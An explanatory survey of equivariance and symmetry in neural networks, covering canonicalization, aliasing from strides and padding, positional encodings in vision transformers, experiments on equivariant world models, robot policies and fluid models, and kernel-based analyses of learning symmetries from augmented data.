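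For a cloud of points in the plane, a frame can come from the line along which the points spread most. The line has two directions, so there are two poses to average. In three dimensions, three such axes give four poses. The method is unstable for clouds that spread equally in several directions, such as the corners of a square. Stretching the square slightly sideways makes the line of greatest spread horizontal, and stretching it slightly upwards makes it vertical, so a tiny change in the input can turn the chosen poses by 90 degrees and make the output jump.

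### Canonicalization

Canonicalization uses a single pose instead of averaging over all of them. It maps every member of an orbit to the same representative, then passes that representative to an unconstrained network. Sorting provides the representative for lists of numbers, and moving the centre of mass to the origin provides it for shifts. The result is exactly invariant and needs only one run of the network. The method does not exclude any invariant function, because the network's output for each representative can be anything. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, mention recent work that puts images and time series in a standard position, which in theory removes the need for symmetry in the later network.

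If the first step, which chooses the pose, returns slightly different poses for two members of an orbit, the network may give them different answers. This step can also introduce jumps. Suppose we sort points in the plane by their horizontal coordinate. If two points have almost the same horizontal coordinate but are far apart vertically, a tiny sideways movement can swap their places in the list, and an unconstrained network may respond with a large change in its output.

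Equivariant outputs cause a further problem on symmetric inputs. To mark an entry of (5, 5, 2), the method sorts the list, marks the first entry, and undoes the sorting. This marks only one of the two fives, which no equivariant function can do, so the method isn't exactly equivariant on this input.

### Subsampling

The proof for convolution assumed that the filter visits every position and that the input has no edges. Image networks usually break both assumptions.

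Most convolutional networks shrink their maps as they go deeper to save computation, for instance by keeping every second position (a stride of two). Take the signal 0, 1, 0, 1 on a ring. Keeping the first and third places gives 0, 0. After a shift by one, the signal is 1, 0, 1, 0, and the same places give 1, 1. The output hasn't shifted with the input, and even its sum has changed. A shift by two would have preserved the symmetry. Strides multiply through a network, as Azulay and Weiss (2018) explain in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* They put the total stride of the network InceptionResNetV2 at 60, so exact invariance holds for only one in 3,600 shifts.

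One study tested how one-pixel shifts affect six trained copies of standard networks, using 1,000 photographs. Shifting an ordinary crop by one pixel changed the top prediction in about 6 to 7 per cent of cases for three of the copies. When the photograph was shrunk and placed on a black background, the figure was 18 to 20 per cent for the same three and approached 30 per cent for some of the others. The changes were rare in classifiers built on early layers and more common in those built on deeper ones. Training on randomly placed crops should have taught the networks to ignore small shifts in general, but their predictions were stable mainly for photographs that resembled the training set.

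Blurring a map before subsampling removes the rapid variation that makes the result sensitive to shifts, but a nonlinear function can bring it back. Azulay and Weiss give the example of the signals (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which differ by a shift. Blurring gives (0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0) and (1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0). Taking every second value leaves (0, 4, 4, 0) and (1, 6, 1, 0), which both add up to 8, so the shift doesn't affect the sum. If the next step keeps only values above 5, however, the sums become 0 and 6. In trained networks with such blurring, a one-pixel shift of a shrunken photograph still changed the prediction about 15 per cent of the time. A network without any subsampling was exactly invariant and about as accurate, but it was feasible only for small images.

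*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) tests VGG-style convolutional networks that average over all positions at the end. Their accuracy still rises and falls periodically as the input shifts, peaking when the shift is a multiple of the stride.

### Borders and last layers

When a filter extends past the edge of an image, networks commonly fill the gap with zeros, which makes the output depend on position. For example, if each number in a row of five 1s is replaced by the sum of itself and its neighbours, with zeros beyond the ends, the result is 2, 3, 3, 3, 2. Repeating the step gives 5, 8, 9, 8, 5. The input was the same everywhere, but the output depends on the distance to the nearest edge, and later layers can use this information about position. For this reason, Cohen and Welling claim shift equivariance only up to edge effects.

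Wrapping the image round, so that the right edge adjoins the left, restores the exact symmetry, but for circular shifts, in which content that leaves one edge re-enters at the opposite edge. When a camera moves, some of the scene leaves the frame and new content enters on the other side. The two photographs aren't circular shifts of each other, so even a perfectly equivariant network may give them different answers.

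A fully connected last layer removes the symmetry altogether. In the conventional design, as King and colleagues describe it, the final maps become one long list and every entry has its own weights. With two positions and weights (3, 1), a feature of strength 1 produces an output of 3 if it is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. Summing or averaging over positions first prevents this but discards where the feature was.

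### Position in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, turns each into a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates each list with a weighted mix of all the others. This mixing, called attention, is on its own equivariant under any reordering of the patches, so it ignores where they are in the image. Designers therefore add a positional encoding. An absolute encoding gives each location its own list of numbers, which deliberately breaks shift symmetry. Cutting out the patches, which for 16-pixel patches is a convolution with a stride of 16, also breaks it, because a shift of a few pixels changes the contents of every patch. Encoding only relative positions doesn't fix this.

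Michaeli and Soudry rebuilt a transformer called XCiT to remove each of these breaks. Their version blurs before every reduction in size, drops the positional encoding, and computes the mixing weights from inner products between features, summed over all positions. A shift moves both features together, so their inner product doesn't change. For example, (1, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0) have the inner product 5, and so do (0, 1, 2) and (0, 3, 1). They compared this version with the original and with one that chooses which positions to keep according to the values there. For example, a rule that keeps either the even or the odd positions, whichever have the larger total, picks 1, 1 from the signal 0, 1, 0, 1 whether or not the signal has shifted.

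| XCiT-Small on ImageNet | Original | Adaptive positions | Alias-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 82.0 | 81.3 | 81.8 |
| Same prediction after a whole-pixel shift (%) | 91.4 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Same prediction after a half-pixel shift (%) | 89.8 | 94.0 | 99.4 |
| Accuracy under the worst shift of up to 3 pixels, in half-pixel steps (%) | 71.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 |
| Training time on eight graphics processors (hours) | 69 | 98 | 487 |

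These shifts wrap round the edges, as the theory requires. In tests that imitate camera movement, the alias-free model was still the most robust of those compared, but its consistency was not guaranteed. The remaining inconsistency comes from the nonlinear function. Replacing that function with a polynomial would make the symmetry exact in theory, but doing so reduced accuracy considerably. Building symmetry into a transformer does not always make it slower. *Quick ViTs* (2025) adds layers for rotations and reflections to large models with the aim of making them faster.

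A network that encodes relative instead of absolute positions can still have features that contain absolute position. On a finite image, relative offsets can reveal it, since a patch whose neighbours all lie to its right must be at the left edge. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) took electron-microscope images of uniform materials, in which no place differs systematically from any other, and tried to predict each patch's coordinates from its features with a linear formula. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing the average. The small version of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, scored 0.86. Its successor DINOv3, which encodes relative positions, scored 0.97. Several transformers trained with labels or captions scored between 0.07 and 0.21, so the architecture alone doesn't determine how much positional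 information the features contain.

The bias caused errors when Pawlowsky and colleagues used DINOv2's features to outline the parts of a battery electrode, and these errors depended on where in the image the material lay. Earlier work had averaged features over flips and rotations, with moderate success, but the features still depended on distance from the centre, which flips and rotations about the centre don't change. Pawlowsky and colleagues instead retrained the models with an encoding based on wrapped distances between patches, which brought the scores on the uniform images below zero. The retrained DINOv2 did about as well as before on standard segmentation tests, though it needed more memory and performed worse on large objects at high resolution.

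### Rotating a grid of pixels

Rotating a square image by 90 degrees moves every pixel exactly onto a pixel position, but rotating it by 45 degrees does not. A pixel one step to the right of the centre lands at about (0.71, 0.71), between four pixel positions, and the usual interpolation splits its value among them in shares of roughly 0.50, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09. This blurs the image, and rotating it back doesn't undo the blur, so these operations no longer form a group and the proofs that assume one hold only approximately. The rotation also moves the corners of the image out of the frame. A molecule stored as a list of coordinates has neither problem, and a network can respect its rotations up to rounding error.

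Subsampling can break equivariance even to quarter turns and reflections. According to *Sample Efficient Semantic Segmentation using Rotation Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2018), the choice of stride affects the equivariance of group convolutions. In a row of four pixels, a stride of two keeps the first and third. After a reflection, it keeps the original fourth and second instead. In a row of five, it keeps the first, third and fifth, and a reflection only reverses their order.

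Most current image models have no rotation symmetry built in, and their features change as the image turns. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) compared the features of letters and other characters with those of rotated copies in four image encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2. Similarity fell as the angle grew, most steeply for DINOv2. They also showed pairs of images to vision-language models and asked whether the second could be a rotated copy of the first. For printed letters turned by 10 to 90 degrees, GPT-5.2 recognised 53 per cent of the true pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79 per cent, while both rejected at least 95 per cent of the false ones. For photographs turned by multiples of 90 degrees, GPT-5.2 recognised 99 per cent. These scores don't measure invariance directly, because the task also tests how a model reasons about rotation. Both models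 have since had successors.

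## Do networks with the right symmetry built in extrapolate in experiments?

Networks with the right symmetry built in do extrapolate in experiments, and the theory nearly guarantees this when the task has the symmetry. Experiments can show how badly a network without the symmetry does on the same inputs, how good the symmetric network was to begin with, and whether its advantage holds when a robot acts on the predictions. They usually train both networks on one part of each orbit, such as a limited range of orientations, and test them on the rest.

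### Training on a quarter of the circle

Wang trained world models on orientations between 0 and 90 degrees about a single axis. He then rotated the observation, action and result of each held-out example together, and compared the worst error outside the training range with the error inside it. The baseline was an ordinary network with 4.5 to 7.4 times as many weights, trained on the same data without augmentation. An error of 1 is no better than predicting no change.

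| Task | Equivariant, every orientation | Ordinary, inside the wedge | Ordinary, worst outside | Ordinary, outside ÷ inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block, predicting positions and angles | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.27 | 16.2 |
| Pushing a block, predicting the network's own features | 0.26 | 1.14 | 15.7 | 12.7 |
| Moving a 3D cloud of points, predicting features | 0.23 | 0.31 | 5.28 | 17.2 |

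The equivariant network's ratio was 1.00 on all three tasks. (The ratios 12.7 and 17.2 are medians over five training runs, while the errors come from one run, so dividing the errors may not give exactly these ratios.) The 12.7 is the weakest evidence, because that ordinary network did worse than predicting no change even on the orientations it had trained on. On the other two tasks, the ordinary network fitted the wedge about as well as the equivariant network but failed outside it.

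Wang repeated the test on 40 recorded episodes from DROID, a collection of robot-arm demonstrations. The arm mostly points down in these recordings, so other orientations are new to the networks. The two networks had almost the same error on the original poses, 0.003 and 0.004. Under random 3D rotations, the ordinary network's error rose by a factor of 11.4, while the equivariant network's didn't change. The recordings are real, but a computer produced the rotated versions, and no robot carried them out.

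The ordinary network extrapolated on some quantities but not others. In the block-pushing task, its error on the pusher's position stayed below 0.1 outside the wedge, because that position depends almost linearly on the command. Its error on the block's orientation rose from 0.77 to 2.33.

Wang separated the effects of two symmetries in a test with several objects. One network applied the same sub-network to each object, ignoring its position, and was also rotation equivariant. A second had only the shared sub-network, and a third had neither symmetry. When Wang put the objects in new places, the ratios were 1.00, 1.00 and 4.7, respectively. When he turned each object to a new orientation, they were 1.00, 16.7 and 10.2, so ignoring position did not help with unseen orientations.

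Some of the extrapolation in these experiments came from parts of the design other than symmetry. Wang trained on scenes with three objects and tested on scenes with up to six. Symmetry can't explain extrapolation to more objects, because no rotation or reordering adds an object. Both kinds of network handled two to six objects, with errors that differed by less than 10 per cent, because each object received the average direction to the others, and an average stays on the same scale regardless of the number of objects.

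### What the ratio of 1.00 can't show

The proof of constant error guarantees a ratio of 1.00, so measuring the ratio only checks the code. The measurement also can't show that the world lacks the symmetry, because rotating the labels along with the inputs assumes the symmetry holds. Wang separately checked whether the block-pushing simulator has it. Away from the walls, rotating a push rotates its result, to within about 0.00002 pixels. When the block hits a wall of the square arena, this holds only for quarter turns.

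The ordinary network's failure is a finding because it was not guaranteed. Training could also have damaged the symmetry if the code had only made the starting weights symmetric. In a small test, Wang trained an ordinary layer with symmetric starting weights on noisy labels. Its weights drifted away from the symmetry under both training procedures he tried, while a layer that can only represent symmetric functions stayed exactly symmetric.

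The size of the advantage is uncertain, partly because this is a single-author preprint and every experiment was small enough to run on a laptop. The synthetic environments are also built from the same components as the equivariant network, so the network can represent them. When Wang added a twisting force between objects, which the equivariant network's layers couldn't express, that network's error inside the wedge was 0.30, compared with 0.07 for the ordinary network. The ordinary network's error still grew by a factor of 11.7 outside the wedge.

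The equivariant network wasn't especially accurate either. Its error of 0.43, mentioned earlier, comes from a separate experiment on point clouds with 512 training examples, in which the ordinary network's error was 0.22 inside the wedge and 3.15 outside. With 16 examples, the ordinary network's errors had been 0.90 inside and 2.03 outside, so for a fixed number of training steps, more data from the wedge reduced its error there but increased it elsewhere. When Wang trained for longer on larger datasets, the error outside the wedge fell to about 0.6 at 2,048 examples, then rose to 0.96 at 8,192.

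The most important objection is that the ordinary network never saw rotated copies. With augmentation over all orientations, its ratio fell from 67 to 1.06 in two dimensions and from 951 to 1.46 in three. These figures come from a separate test, so they aren't comparable with 12.7 and 17.2. Augmentation over half the circle wasn't enough. The ratio for the other half was about 30 for the smallest network and dataset, and about 49 after Wang increased the data 16-fold and the number of weights about 300-fold.

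Wang also tried making an ordinary network symmetric without changing its architecture. Averaging over 4, 12 and 60 rotations gave ratios of 466, 96 and 1.16 respectively, but with 60 rotations each prediction took 85 times as long. Canonicalization, which rotates each input to a standard pose, gave a ratio of 1.00 without extra runs of the network, but it is less accurate near shapes whose standard pose is ambiguous.

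### Acting on the predictions

A world model can control a robot through a planner, a program that tries many sequences of actions in the model and chooses the one with the best predicted result. The planner needs the symmetry too. Suppose it limits the sideways and forward components of each push to 1. A diagonal push can then have length 1.41, but a straight push at most 1. If the best plan uses the full diagonal and the task turns by 45 degrees, the limits rule out the rotated plan. Limiting the total length of the push avoids this, but the planner's random trial actions must also rotate with the task.

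Wang ran 48 block-turning tasks at a familiar orientation and again at unfamiliar ones. With a symmetric planner, the equivariant model's final angle error was the same at every orientation, averaging 7.3 degrees. The ordinary model's error grew by 3.7 degrees at the unfamiliar orientations (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 6.0). With the planner that limits each component, the equivariant model's error still didn't grow on average, but it changed by as much as 34 degrees on individual tasks.

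The equivariant model's advantage was much smaller in control than in prediction. Over 200 point-cloud tasks, the ordinary model's orientation error was only 1.06 times as large at unseen poses as at seen ones. Neither model came close to solving a harder set of tasks, in which the planner had to reach a goal pose described only by the network's features, but the difference between them was clearer there. The equivariant model ended 16.1 degrees from the goal at all five poses tested, while the ordinary model ended 15.2 degrees away at the familiar pose and 48.7 degrees away at the worst of the others.

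### Robot policies at unseen poses

Most robot work of this kind in 2025 and 2026 uses a policy, a network that turns observations directly into actions, usually after training on human demonstrations. The easiest test leaves the robot's surroundings unchanged. In *Canonical Policy*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained policies on demonstrations in their original poses. At test time they applied a random 3D rotation and shift to each observation, fed it to the policy, undid the transformation on the resulting action and executed that action in the simulator. Only their policy, which canonicalizes each point cloud first, stayed stable. Like Wang's rotated recordings, this tests the network. The objects never moved, so the results didn't depend on the arm's limited reach or the direction of gravity, which make the symmetry only approximate in many real tasks.

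*Efficient Hybrid SE(3)-Equivariant Visuomotor Flow Policy via Spherical Harmonics for Robot Manipulation* (2026) goes further and tilts the simulated table and the objects on it. The two policies that respect all 3D rotations and shifts held up best in the unseen tilted scenes. These were E3Flow, which the paper proposes, and the policy from *SE(3)-Equivariant Diffusion Policy in Spherical Fourier Space* (2025). *EquAct* (Zhu, Qi and Zhu, 2025) also moves the whole scene in 18 simulated tasks and adds four physical tasks.

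A policy with the symmetry built in can still do worse than an ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues also ran a benchmark of 12 simulated tasks without added rotations. Their policy succeeded in 58 per cent of trials on average, an ordinary policy called DP3 in 45 per cent, and EquiBot, an older equivariant policy, in 33 per cent. On one stacking task, EquiBot succeeded in 1 per cent of trials and DP3 in 23 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the part of EquiBot that reads the point cloud, because replacing it with DP3's version raised EquiBot's success rate substantially. In the E3Flow paper, too, EquiBot was the only equivariant policy that didn't beat its ordinary rivals.

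The best version in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark had only rotations about the vertical axis built in. A version with all 3D rotations built in scored 56 per cent. Their point clouds are always upright, so full 3D rotation symmetry covers poses that never occur in the data, and estimating a full 3D orientation adds variation.

### Breaking the symmetry by degrees

All these tests assume that the symmetry holds. To see what happens as it fails, Wang added a force to the point-cloud environment that squashes every object along one fixed axis, whichever way the object is turned. A rotation-equivariant network can't represent a fixed direction in the room. He tried five strengths of this force, from none to strong, and five training set sizes, from 32 to 512 examples, all from the 90-degree wedge. Rotating the test labels would have made them wrong, so he generated new test examples at all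 orientations from the altered environment.

The equivariant network had the lower error across orientations in 24 of the 25 combinations. In the other, the ordinary network had slightly lower error after five training runs. After ten, the equivariant network was slightly ahead (0.77 against 0.80), which is effectively a tie. With 512 examples, the equivariant network's error rose from 0.44 without squashing to 0.84 at full strength, while the ordinary network's fell from 2.25 to 0.94. The ordinary network improved because the squashing depends only on a point's position along the fixed axis, so what it learned about the squashing inside the wedge also applied outside.

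The count of 24 overstates the equivariant network's advantage. At full strength, both networks did little better than predicting no change. Five runs were too few for any of the 25 differences to be statistically significant by itself, so the evidence is their consistent direction. Inside the wedge, the ordinary network did better at every strength of squashing with 32 or more examples.

The result also depends on the training data being narrow. In a related test, the training data covered a much wider range of 3D orientations, and the equivariant network's error on those orientations was 604 times as high with the strongest squashing as with none. A network that could depart from the symmetry fitted the strongest case 431 times better. A somewhat wrong symmetry assumption can still improve extrapolation from a narrow range of orientations, but increase error once the data cover the orientations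 being tested.

### Fluids

In an older study, *Incorporating Symmetry into Deep Dynamics Models for Improved Generalization*, Rui Wang (a different Wang from the one behind the world models), Walters and Yu (2020) applied the same design to turbulence. They trained networks on a simulated layer of fluid heated from below to predict its velocity and temperature up to ten steps ahead. They built four versions, each with one symmetry, and tested each on data transformed by that symmetry. For comparison, they also trained ordinary networks on an augmented dataset three times the size of the original.

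| Change to the test data | Ordinary network | Ordinary, with augmentation | Symmetry built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity added | 2.94 | 1.10 | 0.71 |
| Values multiplied by 0 to 2 | 4.30 | 1.54 | 0.67 |
| Quarter turns | 2.78 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Space, time and speed rescaled together | 1.96 | 1.01 | 0.85 |

These are prediction errors in the study's units, and the row for quarter turns comes from a different base network from the others. On unchanged test data, the symmetric networks had errors between 0.65 and 0.71, and the ordinary networks had similar errors. The symmetric networks kept nearly all their accuracy on the transformed data. They lost the most under rescaling, where the symmetry is only approximate because the network tries seven scales and interpolates between grid points.

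If every layer of a convolutional network respects the symmetry of adding a constant velocity, the whole network can only compute a linear function plus a constant, which is useless for turbulence. Wang and colleagues instead subtract the average from each small patch before a convolution and add it back afterwards, a form of canonicalization inside the network.

As in the rotated-label tests, the transformed data assume the symmetry being tested. In fluid heated from below, heat rises, so rotating the data by a quarter turn makes the heat move sideways. A turned camera would record this, but it would not happen in a turned tank. Real fluid with an extra constant velocity would also carry its swirls along, whereas the study's transformation adds the velocity and leaves the swirls in place. The table is therefore good evidence about the networks but weaker evidence about fluids in new conditions.

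The same study also trained networks on ocean currents from the Atlantic, Indian and North Pacific oceans, and tested them on later dates and on an area of the South Pacific. The guarantee doesn't cover these tests, because the test inputs aren't transformed copies of the training data. The symmetric networks still had lower prediction errors than the ordinary ones. The clearest gain was in how the predictions divided energy between large and small swirls. On later dates, the error in this division was 0.77 for one ordinary network and 0.42 for its rotation-equivariant version. Augmentation slightly increased the ordinary network's error.

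### Swapping words in commands

Symmetry can also apply to words. SCAN is a test in which a network translates simple commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In its "add jump" split, which *Equi-Tuning* (2022) describes, the word "jump" appears in the training data only as a command by itself. The test commands combine it with words such as "twice", which appear in training only with other verbs.

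In 2020, Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues proposed in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language* that this kind of generalization is a case of group equivariance. Their group for this split cycles four verbs, say from jump to run to walk to look and back to jump, and the corresponding actions in the output. "Jump twice" is then in the same orbit as "walk twice", so an equivariant network that translates one correctly must translate the other correctly.

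The same works for longer commands. SCAN joins at most two verb phrases, as in "jump twice and look left". Moving both verbs along the cycle gives versions with run and jump, walk and run, and look and walk. Counting the original, two of the four versions don't contain "jump", so the orbit is partly seen. Every test command with "jump" has a version without it in the full set of commands, so a group of only four transformations is enough.

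Another split withholds the phrase "around right" but includes "around left". The useful group for this split exchanges "left" and "right" together with the matching turns. Gordon and colleagues' network does well on both splits. It fails on SCAN's length split, which trains on short action sequences and tests on long ones. Exchanging words doesn't change the length of the action sequence, so all the sequences in an orbit are equally long, and the long test sequences lie on unseen orbits. Someone also has to specify which words are interchangeable.

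Later work mostly used larger symmetry groups. *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (2022) notes that earlier equivariant models could generalize from one command to only a fixed number of new ones, and proposes a design that can reach exponentially many. For instance, with a vocabulary of four verbs, a command containing n verbs would have 4ⁿ versions instead of four if each verb could change independently. *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* (2023) adapts pretrained language models, and introduces new SCAN splits with a group of eight transformations because earlier methods of this kind required too much computation for all but small groups.

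*Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) still uses Gordon and colleagues' network as a comparison, extending its cycle from four verbs to eight. The paper also mentions a 2023 model by Lake and Baroni that does well on SCAN with no such constraint in its layers. That model learns that the verbs are equivalent from training examples in which the meanings of the words have been changed.

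## Can an ordinary network learn a symmetry from examples and extend it?

An equivariant network has its symmetry before training starts, while an ordinary network can only learn one from examples. Examples can show a symmetry in two ways. Some objects may appear in every pose and others in only a few, so the network would have to learn the rule from the first group and apply it to the second. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, compare this to a child who sees a toy from all sides but heavy furniture from only some. Alternatively, engineers may use data augmentation, giving the network transformed copies of every example.

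### One class with a missing pose

Perin and Deny made eight copies of each handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset, rotated in steps of 45 degrees. They then removed all upright copies of one digit, say 5, and used them as a separate test. They trained on the remaining images, except for a random tenth kept for ordinary testing. The training data still contained 5s in the other seven poses and the other nine digits in all eight. A network with built-in symmetry under 45-degree rotations would give each upright 5 the same answer as its rotated copies.

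They trained three kinds of network (a multilayer perceptron, which has only fully connected layers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer) and repeated the test with each of the ten digits as the one with the missing pose. All three did about as well on the ordinary test as on the training data, but considerably worse on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help, and none of the networks showed "grokking", a late jump in generalization that some networks make long after fitting their training data. With more, closer-spaced angles, accuracy on the missing pose rose gradually, and all three networks succeeded once the angles were dense enough.

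The failure resembles that of Marcus's copying networks, which never saw a 1 in the last place. Here no upright training image is a 5, so a network can fit the data perfectly with a rule that upright images are never 5s. (The average over ten digits slightly overstates the problem, since even a perfectly rotation-invariant network would confuse 6 and 9.)

### Predicting by similarity

Perin and Deny explain the failure with a theory of very wide networks. The wider the layers, the less each weight has to move during training. In the limit of infinite width, with squared error as the training objective, the average prediction over random starting weights is the same as that of kernel regression. A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity between two inputs. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs, with coefficients that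 reproduce the training labels. For an infinitely wide network, the architecture determines the kernel, called the neural tangent kernel, and training doesn't change it.

Suppose we arrange an even number of inputs in a ring so that two classes alternate, with labels +1 and −1. Let K be the table of their similarities, and assume that each similarity depends only on how many places apart the two inputs are. Each row of K is then the previous row shifted by one place. Rotated copies of a single image satisfy this assumption in a wide multilayer perceptron, apart from interpolation errors, because the network's kernel depends only on inner products, and rotating both images doesn't change those.

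Now hide the label of input 0, whose true value is +1. Let t be the list of true labels, and let y be the same list with the prediction 1 − ε in place of the hidden label, so that ε is the error. Kernel regression chooses the prediction that makes yᵀK⁻¹y as small as possible. At the minimum the slope with respect to the hidden entry is zero, which means that (K⁻¹y)₀ = 0, or

(K⁻¹t)₀ = ε (K⁻¹)₀₀

Because of the ring structure, multiplying the alternating list t by K returns t times a single number, λ_N. This is the eigenvalue of the highest frequency, since no pattern on the ring changes faster than one that flips at every step. The left-hand side is therefore 1/λ_N. The diagonal entries of K⁻¹ are all equal, so each of them is the average of the inverse eigenvalues. This gives

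ε = (1/λ_N) / average of (1/λ)

The prediction is 1 − ε, so an error above 1 gives the wrong sign and therefore the wrong class. Perin and Deny call ε the spectral error and also derive a version for any finite group.

The smallest useful case has four inputs: object A, object B, A turned by 180 degrees, and B turned by 180 degrees. We hide the label of the first. Suppose that an object has similarity 0.2 to its own turned copy and similarity a to both copies of the other object, so the first row of K is (1, a, 0.2, a). The four eigenvalues are

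- 1.2 + 2a for the constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1)
- 1.2 − 2a for the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1)
- 0.8 for each of (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1)

With a = 0.5, the eigenvalues are 2.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. Their inverses are 0.45, 5, 1.25 and 1.25, which average 1.99, so the error is 5/1.99 = 2.51. The prediction for A is 1 − 2.51 = −1.51, which has the sign of B's label. With a = 0.05, the eigenvalues are 1.3, 1.1, 0.8 and 0.8, and the error is 0.91/1.04 = 0.87. The prediction is 0.13, which barely has the right sign. The sign of the prediction changes at a ≈ 0.13.

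Object B appears in both poses with the same label, which is evidence that turning an object preserves its label, but kernel regression does not use this evidence. It treats the two copies of B only as two inputs with the label −1, which pull the prediction for A towards −1 in proportion to their similarity to A. If a is zero, they have no effect, and the prediction is 0.2, the similarity between A and its turned copy.

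Finer angles help because neighbouring poses of the same object look more alike. In the four-input example, we can imitate this by raising the similarity between the two poses from 0.2 to a larger number s, which changes the last two eigenvalues to 1 − s.

| Similarity between different objects (a) | Similarity between poses of one object (s) | Error | Prediction (correct value +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
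| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

As s approaches 1, the eigenvalue 1 − s approaches zero, its inverse grows without limit, and the error falls to zero. A kernel with s = 1 treats the two poses as the same input, as built-in invariance does. Perin and Deny prove that a convolutional network that averages over all positions at the end has such a kernel for wrapped shifts, so it generalizes perfectly to a missing shift. A fully connected last layer removes this guarantee.

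Real digits don't alternate neatly around a ring, so Perin and Deny averaged the entries of K along its diagonals to impose the ring structure, then checked the result against exact kernel regression on pairs of digits. The formula's predictions closely matched the exact error for fully connected networks and for convolutional networks with a fully connected last layer. They also agreed qualitatively with the results of finite-width networks. On a ten-digit task with 13 images per digit, the theoretical accuracy and a trained network's accuracy rose together as the number of angles grew, with no sudden jump that would suggest the network had learned the symmetry.

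In these experiments, the networks succeeded on the missing pose when it was near other poses of the same digit and far from other digits. Symmetry played no part unless it was built into the architecture. An architecture with a different symmetry can sometimes help even though it wasn't designed to. For example, the convolutional network with averaging also had low but nonzero errors on rotated digits. Perin and Deny suspect that it matches small pieces of stroke that rotated copies share. When they used filters that don't overlap, it failed on some pairs of digits.

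The explanation's main weakness is that it assumes a fixed kernel. Practical networks can change their internal features during training, and therefore the similarities between inputs. Perin and Deny say they can't rule out that such networks learn symmetries on other datasets, with deeper architectures or from other starting weights. Their own trained networks could also change their features and still behaved as the theory predicts, but this evidence comes from small images of digits.

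### Augmenting every example

Augmentation adds every pose of every example to the training data. The remaining question is whether the symmetry the network learns extends to inputs outside the training distribution.

Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, trained five-layer perceptrons on 10,000 digits, with random quarter turns in one experiment and random wrapped shifts to three positions in the other. They left out the digit 9 because it resembles a turned 6. They compared a version with the symmetry built in, one with augmentation only, and one with augmentation plus a penalty on any change in the output when the input is transformed. They measured how much the network's raw scores changed under the transformation, and whether its decisions depended on the same parts of the digit in each pose. For the second measure, they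 used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a decision, turned the maps back to a common pose and computed their similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match.

| Transformation and training | Accuracy (%) | Change in raw scores | Similarity of saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turns, built in | 94.6 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Quarter turns, augmentation | 94.0 | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Quarter turns, augmentation and penalty | 87.9 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
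| Shifts, built in | 96.6 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Shifts, augmentation | 96.2 | 50.8 | 0.57 |
| Shifts, augmentation and penalty | 93.1 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

Augmentation gave almost the same accuracy as the built-in symmetry, but the networks learned a separate set of features for each orientation. These led to the same label on digits like the ones in training. Nothing ties the features together on other inputs, and Moskalev and colleagues found that the learned invariance deteriorated quickly when the input distribution shifted. The penalty preserved the invariance even under a severe distribution shift, but it lowered accuracy by 6 points for rotations and 3 for translations.

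To explain the loss of accuracy, Moskalev and colleagues analysed a linear network with weights W. For an input x and its transformed copy g·x, the penalty is half the squared length of W(x − g·x), and training on it alone shrinks the part of W that responds to the difference x − g·x. If W = (3, 1) and g swaps the two inputs, x = (1, 0) gives the difference (1, −1). The penalty removes the part of W along this direction and leaves (2, 2), the same weights that orbit averaging produced earlier. This reduces the length of W from 3.16 to 2.83. They prove that minimizing the penalty can never increase the network's greatest sensitivity to its input. They also argue that in nonlinear networks it lowers sensitivity to every kind of change, including the changes that distinguish one digit from another, but this claim rests on their experiments, not on the proof.

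### Averaging many networks

Networks trained on augmented data each break the symmetry away from that data, but in different directions, so averaging their outputs can cancel the deviations. A deep ensemble averages the outputs of networks that have the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved that if the training data contain every transformed copy of each example under a finite group, the average over all random starts is exactly equivariant in the limit of infinite width. This holds throughout training and for every input, however far from the training data.

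The proof uses the kernel formula, in which every prediction depends on the similarities between the new input and the training inputs. Rotating the new input changes these similarities in the same way as rotating all the training inputs backwards. Since the augmented training set contains every rotated copy of each image, rotating it backwards only reorders its members. For an invariant task, all copies of an image have the same label, so this reordering does not change the prediction.

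*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024), by Nordenfors and Flinth, shows that ensembles trained on augmented data can be equivariant without infinite width. For example, suppose the symmetry swaps two inputs and one network starts with the weights (3, 1), so that it computes 3x₁ + x₂. A random start is equally likely to give (1, 3). The first network outputs 17 for (5, 2) and 11 for (2, 5), and the second outputs 11 and 17, so their average is 14 for both inputs. If the training data contain every example in both orders, each training step preserves this mirror relationship. The average is therefore invariant before, during and after training, even if neither network is. Orbit averaging achieves the same invariance by averaging one network's outputs over transformed inputs.

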